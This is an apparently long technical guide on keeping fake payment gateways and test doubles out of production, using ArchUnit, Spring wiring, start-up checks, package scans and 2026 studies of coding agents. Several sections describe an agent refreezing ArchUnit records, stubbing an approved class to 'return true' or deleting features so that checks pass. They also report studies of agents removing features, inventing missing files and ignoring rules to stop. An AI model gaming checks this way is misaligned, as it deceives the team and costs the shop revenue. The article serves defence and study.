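By default, ArchUnit fails a rule that selects no classes, but it doesn't check that the package a rule bans exists. A ban on the misspelled `org.mokito..` therefore always passes, so the team has to test each ban by deliberately violating it once, as with import rules.

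Coverage can also shrink when ArchUnit doesn't import part of the program. In Flink, all architecture tests for production code run in one module, and Apache Flink's *flink-architecture-tests-production* tells developers to add each module they want checked to the test module's build file. If they forget one, the rules still match classes in other modules and pass. Schepler, in *Prod architecture tests didn't detect non-public API usage*, reported a violation that the tests had missed, but was not sure whether the fault lay with Flink or with its connector to the Cassandra database.

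### Frozen rules

An old program may break a new rule hundreds of times, and nobody can fix that in a day. ArchUnit lets the team freeze the rule instead:

```java
@ArchTest
static final ArchRule clients_in_one_package = FreezingArchRule.freeze(
    classes().that().implement(PaymentGateway.class)
        .should().resideInAPackage("shop.payments.http.."));
```

On its first run, a frozen rule records all current violations, by default in text files, and passes. Later runs fail only on violations not in the record. When somebody fixes a recorded violation, ArchUnit deletes its entry, so the rule fails if that violation comes back.

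ArchUnit compares violations by their text and ignores line numbers, so an old violation doesn't count as new when code is added above it. But a recorded violation also stays accepted whatever changes inside the class. Suppose the shop's `VoucherGateway` reaches the network through a helper class. The network rule reports it wrongly, and the team freezes the report instead of writing an exemption. If an agent later replaces the body of the gateway's `charge` method with `return true`, the violation's text is unchanged and the test passes. Freezing is safe for violations the team recognizes as old faults. For false alarms, an exemption by name has the same weakness, but it is visible beside the rule.

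Apache Flink's record of frozen rules, from Apache (2022), includes the ban on calling `@VisibleForTesting` methods from production code. According to *flink-architecture-tests*, the project's guide for contributors, a test may fail because a change fixed an old violation, in which case the contributor should commit the updated record. If the change added a violation, the contributor should first check that the report is right and then rework the code, or propose a better rule if the report is wrong. The guide tells contributors to avoid new violations "at all costs". It also excludes classes written in Scala, another language that compiles to bytecode, because ArchUnit handles some of its constructs badly.

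Flink's build servers run the tests with `allowStoreUpdate=false`, which stops ArchUnit from changing its record of known violations. An entry that no longer matches anything then breaks the build. This happened when a developer deleted a line of code listed in the record but left its entry in place. Nuyanzin, in *Archunit violations started to fail in test_misc*, reported that every build was failing. The Go tool godep-cruiser behaves the same way by design because, according to its documentation, an exception should expire when its violation disappears. Otherwise, someone could reintroduce the violation and the forgotten entry would keep the check from catching it.

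The lock has also exposed a fault in the checking. Nuyanzin found that ArchUnit 1.0.0 could not handle classes compiled for Java 21, and the error log shows it trying to remove "obsolete" violations from the locked record. Apparently it no longer detected the old violations and treated them as fixed. Without the lock, it might have emptied the record and passed. Upgrading to version 1.1.0 solved the problem, and teams that move to a new Java version should expect to upgrade ArchUnit too. Version 1.4.2 came out in April 2026.

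### When an agent updates the record

Suppose the location rule is frozen, and an agent that can't reach the payment company writes `SimplePaymentGateway` in `shop.payments`. The test fails. The agent searches the repository for a way to make it pass and finds instructions like Flink's for recording a new violation: set `freeze.refreeze=true` in `archunit.properties`, run the tests again, and undo the setting. With refreezing on, ArchUnit records every violation it finds and reports success.

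Because the last step restores the settings file, the commit contains only the double and one more line in a text file:

```diff
+Class <shop.payments.SimplePaymentGateway> does not reside in a package
+'shop.payments.http..' in (SimplePaymentGateway.java:0)
```

From then on, the rule doesn't report the test double. The lock on the build server doesn't help, because it only stops the server from writing to the record. The agent changed the record earlier, in its own sandbox, and the server uses whatever record is in the commit.

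An agent could also erase all the old records. Apache Flink's *flink architecture tests test* contains a command that regenerates the records of its test-code rules by deleting every record folder and running the tests with refreezing on. It passes the settings on the command line, so no settings file has to change. The command is meant for rare maintenance by people who know what the old records held. The resulting commit is a large rewrite of text files, in which one new line about a payment gateway is hard to spot.

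Rewording a frozen rule can have the same effect by accident. ArchUnit stores each record under the rule's description, so changing the description starts a new record. If the settings allow ArchUnit to write that record, it excuses every violation that exists at the time. Flink's guide says developers should give each frozen rule a fixed description with `as(...)`. The stated reason is to reduce maintenance, but this also protects the old record when a person or an agent rewords the rule.

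ArchUnit also has less visible ways to turn off checks. A line such as `.*PaymentGateway.*` in the file `archunit_ignore_patterns.txt` suppresses every violation whose message matches, for all rules at once, and the annotation `@ArchIgnore` skips a single rule. The rules file can also be edited. As with build files, the remedy is to require a person's approval for any change to the rules, the settings, the ignore patterns and the record. These files seldom change, except for the record, where deletions can go through without approval because they only make the rule stricter.

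The payment rules don't need a record of existing violations. A shop has one or two payment clients, and a team can make them comply in an afternoon. If the team leaves these rules unfrozen, refreezing has no effect on them, and an agent can keep its test double only by changing the rule itself, in a file where a reviewer will notice.

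## Checking which implementation runs in production

Import rules and architecture tests examine code before it runs. They can't detect when a production server mistakenly uses a fake that the team shipped on purpose, for demos or local development, because the code itself is correct.

### How a program chooses its gateway

In the Python shop, one line in `main.py` passes the gateway to the checkout. Larger programs often leave this wiring to a dependency-injection framework, which creates the program's objects at start-up and gives each one to the classes that need it. Spring, a widely used framework for Java, calls these objects beans and lets a team group them into named profiles. Spring's *Environment Abstraction* uses the example of an in-memory database for development and a real one for production. The shop's gateway would follow the same pattern:

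```java
@Configuration
class PaymentConfig {
    @Bean @Profile("production")
    PaymentGateway realGateway(Environment env) {
        return new HttpPaymentGateway(env.getProperty("payment.key"));
    }

    @Bean @Profile("development")
    PaymentGateway fakeGateway() {
        return new FakePaymentGateway();
    }
}
```

At start-up, Spring reads the active profiles, usually from the setting `spring.profiles.active`, and registers only the beans that belong to them. When Spring creates `Checkout`, it looks for a bean of type `PaymentGateway` and passes it to the constructor. If no profile is active, Spring finds no gateway and stops with a `NoSuchBeanDefinitionException`.

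Spring also offers two ways to make the fake a fallback. Beans in the profile `default` apply only when no other profile is active, and an exclamation mark reverses a profile, so `@Profile("!production")` registers a bean whenever `production` is inactive. The table compares the three placements of the fake, with the real client always under `production`:

| Active profiles on the production server | Fake under `development` | Fake under `default` | Fake under `!production` |
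|---|---|---|---|
| `production` | real client | real client | real client |
| none | does not start | fake | fake |
| `prodution` (misspelled) | does not start | does not start | fake |
| `production` and `development` | does not start | real client | real client |

In the last row, the first placement fails because Spring finds two gateways and can't choose between them. `!production` is the only placement where a spelling mistake lets customers take goods without paying, even though it looks like a safety measure.

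Many programs use a simple flag instead of profiles:

```python
if os.environ.get("USE_MOCKS"):
    gateway = FakePaymentGateway()
else:
    gateway = HttpPaymentGateway()
```

Leaving `USE_MOCKS` unset is safe here, but setting it to `false` turns the fake on, because Python treats any non-empty string as true. Spring's `@ConditionalOnProperty` annotation has a milder version of this problem. By default it accepts any value except `false`, so `USE_MOCKS=0` would select the fake. Both programs should accept only `true`, which in Spring requires `havingValue = "true"`.

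### A missing key and a shop that starts anyway

The fake can also take over without a flag. Suppose a developer wants the shop to run on any laptop and writes the configuration so that the fake fills in whenever there is no real client:

```java
@Bean @ConditionalOnProperty("payment.key")
HttpPaymentGateway realGateway(Environment env) {
    return new HttpPaymentGateway(env.getProperty("payment.key"));
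}

@Bean @ConditionalOnMissingBean(PaymentGateway.class)
FakePaymentGateway fakeGateway() {
    return new FakePaymentGateway();
}
```

The failure then goes as follows:

1. The team moves the shop to a new server and forgets to copy the variable `PAYMENT_KEY`.
2. Spring finds no value for `payment.key` and skips the real client.
3. Spring finds no other `PaymentGateway` and creates the fake.
4. `Checkout` receives the fake, and the shop starts without an error or a warning.
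5. Customers order, the fake approves every charge, and the warehouse ships the goods.

An empty key would do less harm than a missing one. The property would exist, so Spring would create the real client, and the payment company would refuse every charge.

`@ConditionalOnMissingBean` lets a library supply a default that the application can replace. Spring's *Creating Your Own Auto-configuration* recommends using it only in auto-configuration classes, which Spring loads after the application's own beans. Elsewhere, the result depends on the order in which Spring processes the definitions. Moving the fake into a library's auto-configuration would fix the order, but the shop would still start without a key. Unlike a default date formatter, which still formats dates, a fake payment gateway is a poor default because it charges nobody.

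### No default

The first remedy is to give the real client the general case and the fake a profile that somebody has to name:

```java
@Bean @Profile("!demo")
PaymentGateway realGateway(Environment env) {
    return new HttpPaymentGateway(env.getRequiredProperty("payment.key"));
}

@Bean @Profile("demo")
PaymentGateway fakeGateway() {
    return new FakePaymentGateway();
}
```

Without a profile, or with a misspelled one, Spring now tries to create the real client. `getRequiredProperty` throws an exception if the key is missing, and start-up fails. In Python, `os.environ["PAYMENT_KEY"]` has the same effect, while `os.environ.get("PAYMENT_KEY")` returns `None` and lets the program continue.

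Spring's `ApplicationContextRunner` can test this rule without a payment company, because it builds a small program from chosen configuration classes:

```java
@Test
void refusesToStartWithoutKey() {
    new ApplicationContextRunner()
        .withUserConfiguration(PaymentConfig.class)
        .run(context -> assertThat(context).hasFailed());
}
```

The earlier configuration fails this test because it starts without error using the fake. The test therefore protects against a coding agent that restores the default after hitting the start-up error in its own sandbox, unless the agent also edits the test.

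The drawback is that a missing key now closes the whole shop, including the product pages. This matters little during a release if the old servers keep running until the new ones have started, but it matters more if somebody deletes the key by accident and a server restarts at night. The start-up check also accepts a made-up key, such as the placeholder in the Columbia group's journal app. The program could test the key at start-up by sending the payment company one harmless authenticated request, but then an outage at the company would stop the shop from restarting.

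### A list of approved implementations

The second remedy looks at the object that the wiring has produced. The Python shop can run this check in `main.py`, just before it accepts orders:

```python
# shop/startup.py
APPROVED = {"shop.payments.http_gateway.HttpPaymentGateway"}

def check_gateway(gateway):
    cls = type(gateway)
    name = f"{cls.__module__}.{cls.__qualname__}"
    if name not in APPROVED:
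        raise SystemExit(f"refusing to start with {name}")
```

The check rejects the wrong object however it got there, whether it is a fake selected by a setting, a `MagicMock`, or a `SimplePaymentGateway` that passes every import rule. It uses `type` because the more common `isinstance` would also accept a mock created with `MagicMock(spec=HttpPaymentGateway)` or a subclass of the real client that overrides `charge`.

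If the shop wraps its payment client in a `RetryingPaymentGateway`, the check finds only the outer class, so it also has to look at the object inside, which may be a fake. Spring sometimes wraps a bean in a generated class with a different name, so a simple comparison of class names can reject the real client.

Each new payment client needs its own line in the list, and if the team forgets to add it, the release won't start. The team should therefore run the check on a staging server (a copy of production for final tests) that is wired the same way as production. An agent can add its own class to the list, so a person needs to approve changes to this file, as with the build file.

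A mocking library could also block its own use in production. In *feat* (2023), scr2em proposed this for Mock Service Worker, a JavaScript library that answers a web page's requests with prepared replies. The library would stop with an error in production unless the developer had set an option called `dangerouslyRunInProduction`. The first draft seems to have reversed the condition. It passed `!dangerouslyRunInProduction && isProduction()` to a function that normally throws when its condition is false, so the library would have stopped during development and run in production without the option set, which the change was meant to prevent. scr2em noticed that the change broke the existing tests. A start-up check needs two tests, one with the real client and one with a fake.

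The reviewer wanted an error message that told developers to enable mocking conditionally but didn't name the bypass option, so that only people who read the documentation would find it. This makes sense where coding agents work, because an agent may treat a bypass named in an error message as the fix.

### Removing the mock branch at build time

Code for the browser can't read the server's settings, so the build has to insert them. Bundlers replace a flag with its value, notice that a condition can never be true, and drop the branch along with everything that only the branch imports. Vite, a build tool for browser code, has a constant for this:

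```ts
// src/main.ts
let gateway: PaymentGateway = new HttpPaymentGateway();
if (import.meta.env.DEV) {
  const { FakePaymentGateway } = await import('./payments/fake');
  gateway = new FakePaymentGateway();
}
```

In a production build, the condition becomes `if (false)`, and the package no longer contains the fake. *Exclude your mock data and other modules from your production bundle* describes the same technique for mock services in SharePoint add-ons, using a flag called `DEBUG`.

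The result depends on the build machine's settings. Vite's *Env Variables and Modes* explains that `DEV` is true for every value of `NODE_ENV` except `production`. If a build server has `NODE_ENV=staging`, the shipped shop uses the fake. The command `vite build --mode development` leaves `DEV` false because the mode is a separate setting.

A missing flag can also keep the branch in the package. ismay (2021), in *msw not being tree shaken from client bundle (dead code elimination bug)*, reported this for Next.js, a framework for building websites. The site loaded Mock Service Worker only if `NEXT_PUBLIC_API_MOCKING` equalled `enabled`. When the variable was undefined, the mock code stayed in the production build and increased the first page load from 63 kB to 112 kB. Another user explained that Next.js replaces only variables that have a value, so the build couldn't evaluate the condition.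 Setting the variable to anything other than `enabled` removed the code. Vite replaces a missing variable with `undefined`, so the same condition should not cause this problem there.

Next.js also warns that a built site no longer responds to changes in these variables. If a team builds a package with mocking on, tries it in a demo and then promotes it to production, production will use the mocks too. Correcting the variable on the production server won't turn them off, which could confuse an operator. The Next.js sample code makes this mistake easy. According to rsnext's *Mock Service Worker Example*, a copy of the sample, mocking is on by default even in production so that developers have a working preview before they have built a real service.

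Java programs can have their wiring fixed in the same way. Spring's *Ahead-of-Time Processing* explains that a program using this optimization evaluates its conditions during the build, and nobody can switch off the resulting beans later. This makes the configuration that fell back to the fake worse, because a build machine normally has no payment key. The build would choose the fake, and the production server would run it even with a valid key.

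With the wiring fixed at build time, a wrong setting on a production server can no longer select the fake, but a wrong setting on the build machine affects every server. Fixed wiring can also remove useful features. In *Document that properties that change an application's beans are fixed at build time*, derkoe reported that a Spring program compiled this way returned "not found" to health checks from Kubernetes, a system that runs programs on many machines and restarts those that fail. The team also needs a second build for demos, and testing that build does little to verify the one customers use.

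### Mock servers in the browser

Mock Service Worker can get past even an approved list. It uses a service worker, a script that the browser runs between a page and the network. According to the project, it intercepts requests at the network level, so the application's own code needs no change. The page still uses the real `HttpPaymentGateway`, which would pass a check of its class, but the request never leaves the browser. The damage also differs from that of a fake on the server, because the customer sees a confirmed order that the shop never receives.

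Both the code that starts Mock Service Worker and its worker script, `mockServiceWorker.js`, can end up in production. The team should import the startup code only in development. The command `npx msw init public/` copies the script into the project's public folder, and Mock Service Worker advises developers to commit it to Git. According to Vite's *Static Asset Handling*, a build copies the public folder into the finished site unchanged. Mock Service Worker's *public/mockServiceWorker.js* has a comment at the top instructing developers not to serve it in production, but no file imports the script, so an import rule can't find it and the bundler doesn't remove it.

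The script does nothing on its own. In Lightrun's *How can I prevent mockServiceWorker.js from being added to build folder?*, a copy of a discussion on GitHub, the library's maintainer explains that it stays idle until the application calls `worker.start()`. He suggests deleting it in the automated build if it bothers the team:

```
vite build && rm -f dist/mockServiceWorker.js
```

This takes one line and gives some protection if the mock branch is still in the production build. `worker.start()` can't load its script, so the page probably shows an error or sends its requests to the real server.

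### Searching the finished package

The last remedy examines what the build has produced, whatever the build file says. A Python wheel is a zip archive, so a short script can search it:

```python
# scan_package.py
import re, sys, zipfile

PATHS = re.compile(r"(^|/)(tests|fixtures)/|mockServiceWorker\.js")
TEXT = re.compile(r"unittest\.mock|class \w*(Fake|Mock|Stub)\w*")

found = False
with zipfile.ZipFile(sys.argv[1]) as package:
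    for name in package.namelist():
        text = package.read(name).decode("latin-1")
        for hit in (PATHS.search(name), TEXT.search(text)):
            if hit:
                print(f"{name}: {hit[0]}")
                found = True
sys.exit(found)
```

If the shop ships its fake beside the real client, the script prints `shop/payments/fake.py: class FakePaymentGateway` and fails. For a Java program packaged by Spring, `jar tf shop.jar | grep -i mockito` finds the mocking library if it was packed into the jar, whether because someone deleted its `test` scope or because it came in through another project.

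Browser packages are harder to search because bundlers shorten class names. Bundlers keep text inside quotation marks, so the team can search for `[MSW]`, which begins the message that Mock Service Worker prints when it starts. The team can also put a rare word in every fixture, such as the customer's name, and search for that.

Finding mock code or data in production files doesn't prove that the fake runs. In *mocked data included on production main js file angular*, a team found all its mock data in the main file of its production site, although every request went to the real service. The reply suggested that the team had imported the mock code in the wrong place. The team should remove the data even though it is unused, since anyone can open that file and read any test customers' details or plans for new features it contains.

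The scan takes seconds, but its main drawback is false alarms. Names can trigger them, as with an ArchUnit name rule, and the scan also reports every fake that the team ships on purpose.

### Demos and other exceptions

Some deployments need fakes. A salesperson may want to show the checkout without a real card, and a preview deployment may have no service to call. In *Storybook on serverless/aws*, a developer published a Storybook, a browsable catalogue of a site's interface components, that needed Mock Service Worker's script. The packaging left the script out, and the catalogue reported errors.

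The checks described above would stop such deployments too. If the team's answer is a general switch such as `SKIP_CHECKS=true`, one wrong setting on the production server again lets customers take goods for free. A recorded exemption permits one fake in one place. The start-up check can hold the record if it also looks at something that a demo should never share with the real shop, such as the order database:

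```python
APPROVED = {
    ("shop.payments.http_gateway.HttpPaymentGateway", "orders"),
    # sales demo; payments team; review by 2027-03-31
    ("shop.payments.fake.FakePaymentGateway", "demo-orders"),
}
```

`check_gateway` now checks the gateway and database as a pair. If somebody selects the fake on the production server, the shop won't start, because the fake isn't allowed to run with `orders`. If somebody copies all the demo's settings there, the shop starts, but its orders go to a database that the warehouse doesn't ship from. The comment gives reviewers the reason for the exemption, the team to ask and a date after which to delete the exemption. The package scan needs the same entry so that it accepts `fake.py` but still reports any new fake.

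### The real name with a canned body

The table shows how the four remedies affect the five routes in the Python shop. The canned response has two rows, one for each of its forms, and the imported double is assumed to be in the package:

| Route | No default | Approved list | Branch removed in build | Package scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imported double | missed | caught | missed | caught |
| Library mock | missed | caught | missed | caught |
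| Hand-written double | missed | caught | missed | missed, if the name is neutral |
| Canned response, always | missed | missed | missed | missed |
| Canned response, in the error handler | missed | missed | missed | missed |
| Configured double | caught, if the setting is missing | caught | caught, if the build's settings are right | caught |

Suppose an agent leaves `HttpPaymentGateway` in its usual file but reduces `charge` to `return True`, so the shop takes no money. Every check still passes. The program starts because the key is present, the class has the approved name, the build has no branch to remove, and the package contains no mocking library, fixture or class called `Fake`.

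The approved list makes editing an approved class more attractive to an agent that is trying to get the program to start, because an edited class still passes while a new one fails at once. The team needs evidence from outside the program to find the canned client. It could compare the orders recorded as paid each day with the payment company's list of charges, though some of the goods may have shipped by then.

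## How agents respond to written and enforced architecture rules

Every check described so far leaves an agent some way to keep its test double, such as editing an approved class or changing the rule itself. An agent's response depends partly on how it learns of the rule. A team can write the rule as an instruction the agent reads before it starts, or enforce it with a check that fails when the agent breaks the rule.

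### A sentence and a failing check

Coding agents start each session with no memory of the project, so teams keep instructions for them in text files that the tools load automatically. The usual ones are `AGENTS.md`, an open format that several tools read, and `CLAUDE.md`, which Claude Code reads. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), a census of 22,854 GitHub repositories with at least 1,000 stars, found such instructions in 26.3% of them, according to Ghimire and Damian, and 74% of the directives gave no reason. The shop's file might contain:

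```
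## Architecture
- Code under shop/ must not import from tests/ or unittest.mock.
- Every payment client must send its request to the payment company.
- If you cannot reach the payment company, stop and ask.
```

An agent that imports `FakePaymentGateway` into `main.py` sees no error if only this file forbids the import. With `check_imports.py`, the agent gets an error with the file and line. No import checker can enforce the last instruction, which concerns the agent's behaviour rather than the code.

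Agents seem to follow some written instructions well and ignore others. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) measured compliance with each instruction separately and found that it clustered strongly at two levels, so an average describes few instructions well. The instructions also differed sharply in whether anyone could verify them.

*AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) cites an experiment in which instruction files raised the cost of running an agent by over 20% without significantly improving its success. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026) advises against repeating what a linter already checks, because the repetition can distract the agent from more important rules. The shop could leave the import ban to the check and keep the line about stopping in the file, since nothing else enforces it.

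### Rules that the code already broke

Ghimire and Damian tested whether projects' code obeys the dependency rules in their instruction files. A keyword search found 1,645 candidate sentences in 875 projects. A language model picked out the dependency rules and translated each into a list of folders and forbidden imports. One researcher then reviewed every translation. About half of the sentences that stated a rule were too vague to check, which left 184 rules from 115 projects.

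The researchers confirmed that the code already broke 33 of these rules, or 18%, on the day they were written. One Go project banned `encoding/json` from its business code when 107 imports there already used it, and all 107 remained at the end of the study. In 26 of the 33 cases, every import that broke the rule was older than the project's first instruction file, so the teams seem to have described the architecture they wanted.

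A project's instructions sometimes forbid an import that the surrounding code uses everywhere. For example, if a project banned test doubles from production code but three old modules still contained them, an agent that copied the existing code would add them to a fourth module. Nobody knows whether agents tend to follow the instructions or the code, and Ghimire and Damian propose an experiment to find out. Until then, they advise teams to mark such a rule as a goal and list its current exceptions. A frozen ArchUnit rule records those exceptions automatically.

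New violations were rare. The researchers followed 7,480 later commits that changed files covered by a rule:

| | Agent-assisted commits | Other commits |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | 1,728 | 5,752 |
| Confirmed new violations | 5 | 9 |
| Rate | 0.29% | 0.16% |

Within projects, the odds of a violation were 2.6 times as high in agent-assisted commits as in other commits, but the difference is not statistically significant (95% interval 0.7 to 10.2). The researchers estimate that a conclusive result would require about 54,000 commits. Some agents leave no trace in a commit, which makes the two groups look more alike than they are.

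The low rates don't show that written rules work, because the study had no comparable projects without them. Most commits also offer no reason to break a rule. An agent is more likely to import a fake gateway after failing to reach the payment company than while correcting text on the shop's home page. None of the rules that Ghimire and Damian quote concerns test code.

The checker reported 51 rules as broken from the start, and reviewers rejected 18 of those reports, mostly because the translated rule did not match its author's meaning or left out a stated exception. Reviewers confirmed violations in only 14 of the 30 later commits it flagged, so a build that enforced these rules without review would have blocked more correct commits than faulty ones.

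The violations the checker missed suggest that 18% is too low. If it missed them at the same rate across all 129 rules that passed throughout, the code broke about 16 more rules. Older tools also miss violations, as the benchmark of ten Java checkers showed.

### Repairs with and without located findings

*Fixed or Deleted?* (Wynter, 2026) measured what agents do when a checker reports the exact location of a rule violation. The study planted 31 defects in 25 pull requests (proposed code changes) to ten open-source projects and added five correct pull requests as controls. Three Anthropic models of increasing size, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, worked on each pull request five times per condition.

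In one condition, the agent worked alone and was told to review the change against the project's conventions and fix any problems. In the other, it received findings from a checker called CodeAssure. Each finding gave the location of a violation and the goal of the repair, but not the fix itself. Wynter is affiliated with the company that develops and sells CodeAssure.

A repair counted only if the code also compiled and kept the feature that the pull request had added:

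| Model | Repaired, alone | Repaired, with findings |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 26% | 69% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 46% | 90% |
| Fable 5.1 | 45% | 93% |

Sonnet with findings repaired twice as many runs as Fable alone and cost about a fifth as much, 17 cents per change against 91.

The findings helped most with rules that an agent cannot infer from the code. Without them, every model still repaired at least 14 of 15 runs in which the code itself revealed the defect, such as a renamed function whose callers still used the old name. On architecture rules, such as a ban on data modules importing web routes, Fable repaired 13 of 45 runs without findings and all 45 with them, ignoring whether the code compiled. Wynter takes this as a sign that models differ more in how well they discover the rules than in how well they fix a violation once it is pointed out.

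Wynter's defect classes do not include test doubles. A forbidden import of `tests.fakes` resembles the planted layering violations, so findings that give the violation's location would probably help with it. The results are less informative about a hand-written fake such as `SimplePaymentGateway`. Fixing it may require a service the agent cannot reach, an obstacle that no agent in the study faced.

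Agents that received findings also had different instructions and could make a second attempt. Wynter's team wrote both the scoring program and the checker. It defined how to recognise each planted defect before any agent ran, and it published the outcome of every run. But it added the scoring rules for emptied files and for reverted renames after looking at results, and these rules changed the outcome of nine runs. These choices could inflate the gain, but they alone are unlikely to explain a gain of more than 40 percentage points for all three models.

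### Deleting the feature to clear the finding

An agent can satisfy a rule by deleting the code that breaks it. Fable working alone removed the feature in 44 of 125 runs, Sonnet in 31 and Haiku in 13. Scored only on whether the defect was gone, Fable would have had an 80% success rate.

CodeAssure has a separate check that reports when an agent deletes a file that the pull request added. Wynter also ran the agents with this check turned off:

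| Model | Features removed, alone | With findings, deletion check off | With findings, deletion check on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 13 of 125 | 19 of 125 | 7 of 125 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 31 of 125 | 29 of 125 | 2 of 125 |
| Fable 5.1 | 44 of 125 | 17 of 125 | 0 of 125 |

Findings without the deletion check did little to stop Sonnet from deleting features, and Haiku deleted more features with them than it did alone. In the shop, an agent told that `SimplePaymentGateway` breaks a rule could delete both the class and the call to `charge`. A checker would then have no double to report, and `place_order` would mark every order as paid without charging for it. The team therefore needs a rule that requires certain code to exist, such as the dependency-cruiser rule that `main.ts` must reach the real client.

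A check for deleted files misses smaller deletions. Wynter's team examined 851 repairs that had passed the automatic scoring and found 21 in Python that kept the file but removed the behaviour the pull request had added. For example, an agent satisfied a layering rule by deleting a validator. Four other repairs, in Rust and C++, were stubs, the study's closest examples of a canned response. The team found these stubs only by inspecting the changes.

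An incomplete report can also mislead an agent. One pull request left four calls to a function without a newly required argument, and the checker reported only one of them. In four of five runs, Haiku fixed that call and stopped, although it had fixed all four in every run without the checker's report. If the shop's check reports a fake payment gateway but has no rule for the fake mail sender beside it, the agent may leave the mail sender in place.

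Vague instructions led agents to change correct code. When asked to review and fix the five correct pull requests, Sonnet edited the code in every run and Haiku in 64% of runs. Fable edited it in 80% of runs and deleted the feature in the other 20%. When the checker reported nothing, no agent changed any code. A general request to "remove any leftover mocks" could therefore lead an agent to remove a fake that the shop keeps on purpose.

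### Tools that know no project rules

Wynter also ran nine free tools on the same pull requests without any project-specific rules. Together they found 8 of the 31 defects, and the Rust compiler and its linter found 6 of those. CodeAssure found all 31, but its configuration contained each project's rules, including the kinds of rule deliberately broken for the study. Wynter acknowledges that the comparison shows the value of knowing a project's rules, not that CodeAssure is a better general-purpose analyser.

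The payment rules are also specific to one project. No tool has a default rule that a class implementing `PaymentGateway` must send a network request, so the team has to write it. Free tools such as ArchUnit and Import Linter can then enforce it. A review by another AI system also lacks such project-specific rules by default. Sonnet repaired 46% of runs with comments from GitHub Copilot's code review in its default configuration, the same as it did alone.

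### Turning an instruction file into checks

Teams that have already written their rules in `AGENTS.md` can try to generate the checks from that text. Sharma (2026), in *ContextCov*, presents a tool that does this in five steps:

1. It parses the file into a tree of headings and list items, so that "Use pytest" under "Backend" and "Testing" applies only to backend tests.
2. A language model rewrites each instruction as a sentence that makes sense by itself.
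3. The model sorts the sentences into four groups: commands, code patterns, structural rules, and design principles that need judgement.
4. A coding agent writes a short Python check for each rule in the first three groups and a set of review questions for each design principle.
5. The tool stores the results in a file that developers can read and correct.

ContextCov enforces each kind of rule differently. It places small wrapper scripts ahead of the real programs, so an agent that types a forbidden command gets an error. It searches syntax trees for code patterns and an import graph for structural violations. A language model checks code against the design principles, and the violations it finds produce only warnings.

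In the shop, the ban on importing `tests` would become a check on the import graph. The rule that payment clients must send a request might become a code pattern or a warning from the model. The instruction to "stop and ask" fits none of the groups.

Sharma tested ContextCov on 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark built from real GitHub issues. One group of agents received only the instruction file. A second group also got comments from a language model that reviewed their patches, and a third got ContextCov's error messages. The last two groups had up to five rounds of correction:

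| Feedback | No violations, by ContextCov's checks | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction file only | 67.0% | 53.0% |
| Comments from a reviewing model | 50.3% | 52.3% |
| ContextCov's error messages | 88.3% | 57.3% |

The compliance figures favour ContextCov because they come from its own checks, whose results the third group had already seen. When the reviewing model graded the same patches, its own group scored best. The benchmark's tests are a fairer measure. On those, ContextCov passed 13 more of the 300 tasks than the instruction file alone, a small but statistically significant gain.

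The 12 repositories had no instruction files suited to the test, so a language model generated some from existing documentation and settings. Files that people write may be vaguer. Human reviewers examined a sample of 384 violations that the checks had reported in existing code and judged 82.8% of the reports correct.

ContextCov interprets unclear instructions strictly, so "Use pnpm" blocks the package managers npm, yarn and bun everywhere, even if the author had one folder in mind. Sharma argues that a developer can correct a false alarm, while a missed violation stays in the code. Interpreted the same way, an unqualified "Do not use mocks" in the shop's file could block the mocks in its tests, so the team should name the folder the rule covers.

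### Adding a step and stopping

The shop's instruction to stop and ask may be the hardest to follow. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) tested four agents on 106 issues from 49 open-source projects that have rules for AI-written contributions. Some projects require contributors to disclose AI use or run certain checks. Others ban AI contributions or reserve a step, such as opening the pull request, for a human.

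The researchers first let each agent work without help. If it broke the rule, they sent one message that named the exact clause and asked the agent to fix its submission. The ranges cover the four agents:

| Rule | What it asks of the agent | Complied unaided | Complied after the message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the required checks | add a step | 4–92% | 90–100% |
| Disclose the use of AI | add a step | 17–40% | 55–97% |
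| Do not contribute | give up the work | 0% | 0–23% |
| Leave a step to a human | stop | 0% | 0–33% |

The paper's summary reports 77–100% recovery on the two rules that add a step, but its results show 55% for GPT-5.3-Codex on disclosure, because that agent often named the wrong company as its maker.

Part of the problem was that agents didn't look for the rules, opening the relevant file in only 12 of 347 unaided runs. Quoting the ban in the file that agents load at the start raised refusals to 10% for GPT-5.5 and left the other three agents at zero. Even after the message that named the ban, GPT-5.5 kept its contribution in all 30 cases. Yang and colleagues conclude that agents follow instructions to extend their work but resist instructions to undo it.

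The figures for leaving a step to a human come from only 9 or 10 runs per agent, and the 33% is three of one agent's nine runs. An agent that never left the step to a human in nine runs could still have a true rate of about a third. A ban on AI contributions also differs from a missing payment key, because obeying the ban means discarding a working fix that the user asked for, whereas the shop's owner would rather hear about the missing key than receive a fake.

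*The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (2026) is closer to the shop's case. The researchers withheld facts the agents needed, for instance by deleting the files that contained them. Anthropic's Opus model reported the missing file in all eight trials and Fable in six of eight, but Haiku invented the file in three of eight. Some models can therefore stop when something they need is missing, but the samples are too small to show how often they would do so with a payment service.

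### An error message with an honest way out

If agents add steps more readily than they stop, a team can make the report of a blocked task into a step. An error message from the shop's check could read:

```
shop/payments/simple_gateway.py: SimplePaymentGateway sends no request.
Rule: payment clients must call the payment company.
Fix:  write the client in http_gateway.py from the company's documentation.
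      Let it raise GatewayUnavailable when the call fails.
No key or network? Add a line to BLOCKED.md with the command you ran and
      the error you got. Your task is then complete.
```

Like CodeAssure's findings and ContextCov's messages, the first three entries give the violation and the next action. The last one lets the agent finish without inventing an approval. The check passes if the agent writes the real client, even though the client has never reached the payment company. If it shipped by mistake, the checkout would mark each order as awaiting payment, and the warehouse would hold the goods.

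The release build, which the agent doesn't run, then refuses to ship unfinished work:

```python
# check_blocked.py, run only by the release build
import sys
from pathlib import Path

entries = Path("BLOCKED.md").read_text().strip()
if entries:
    sys.exit(f"Not ready for release:\n{entries}")
```

None of these studies tested such a file. An agent might overuse it and report a blocked task after one failed call, but that would take only a few minutes of the owner's time, while an undetected fake could cost weeks of revenue.

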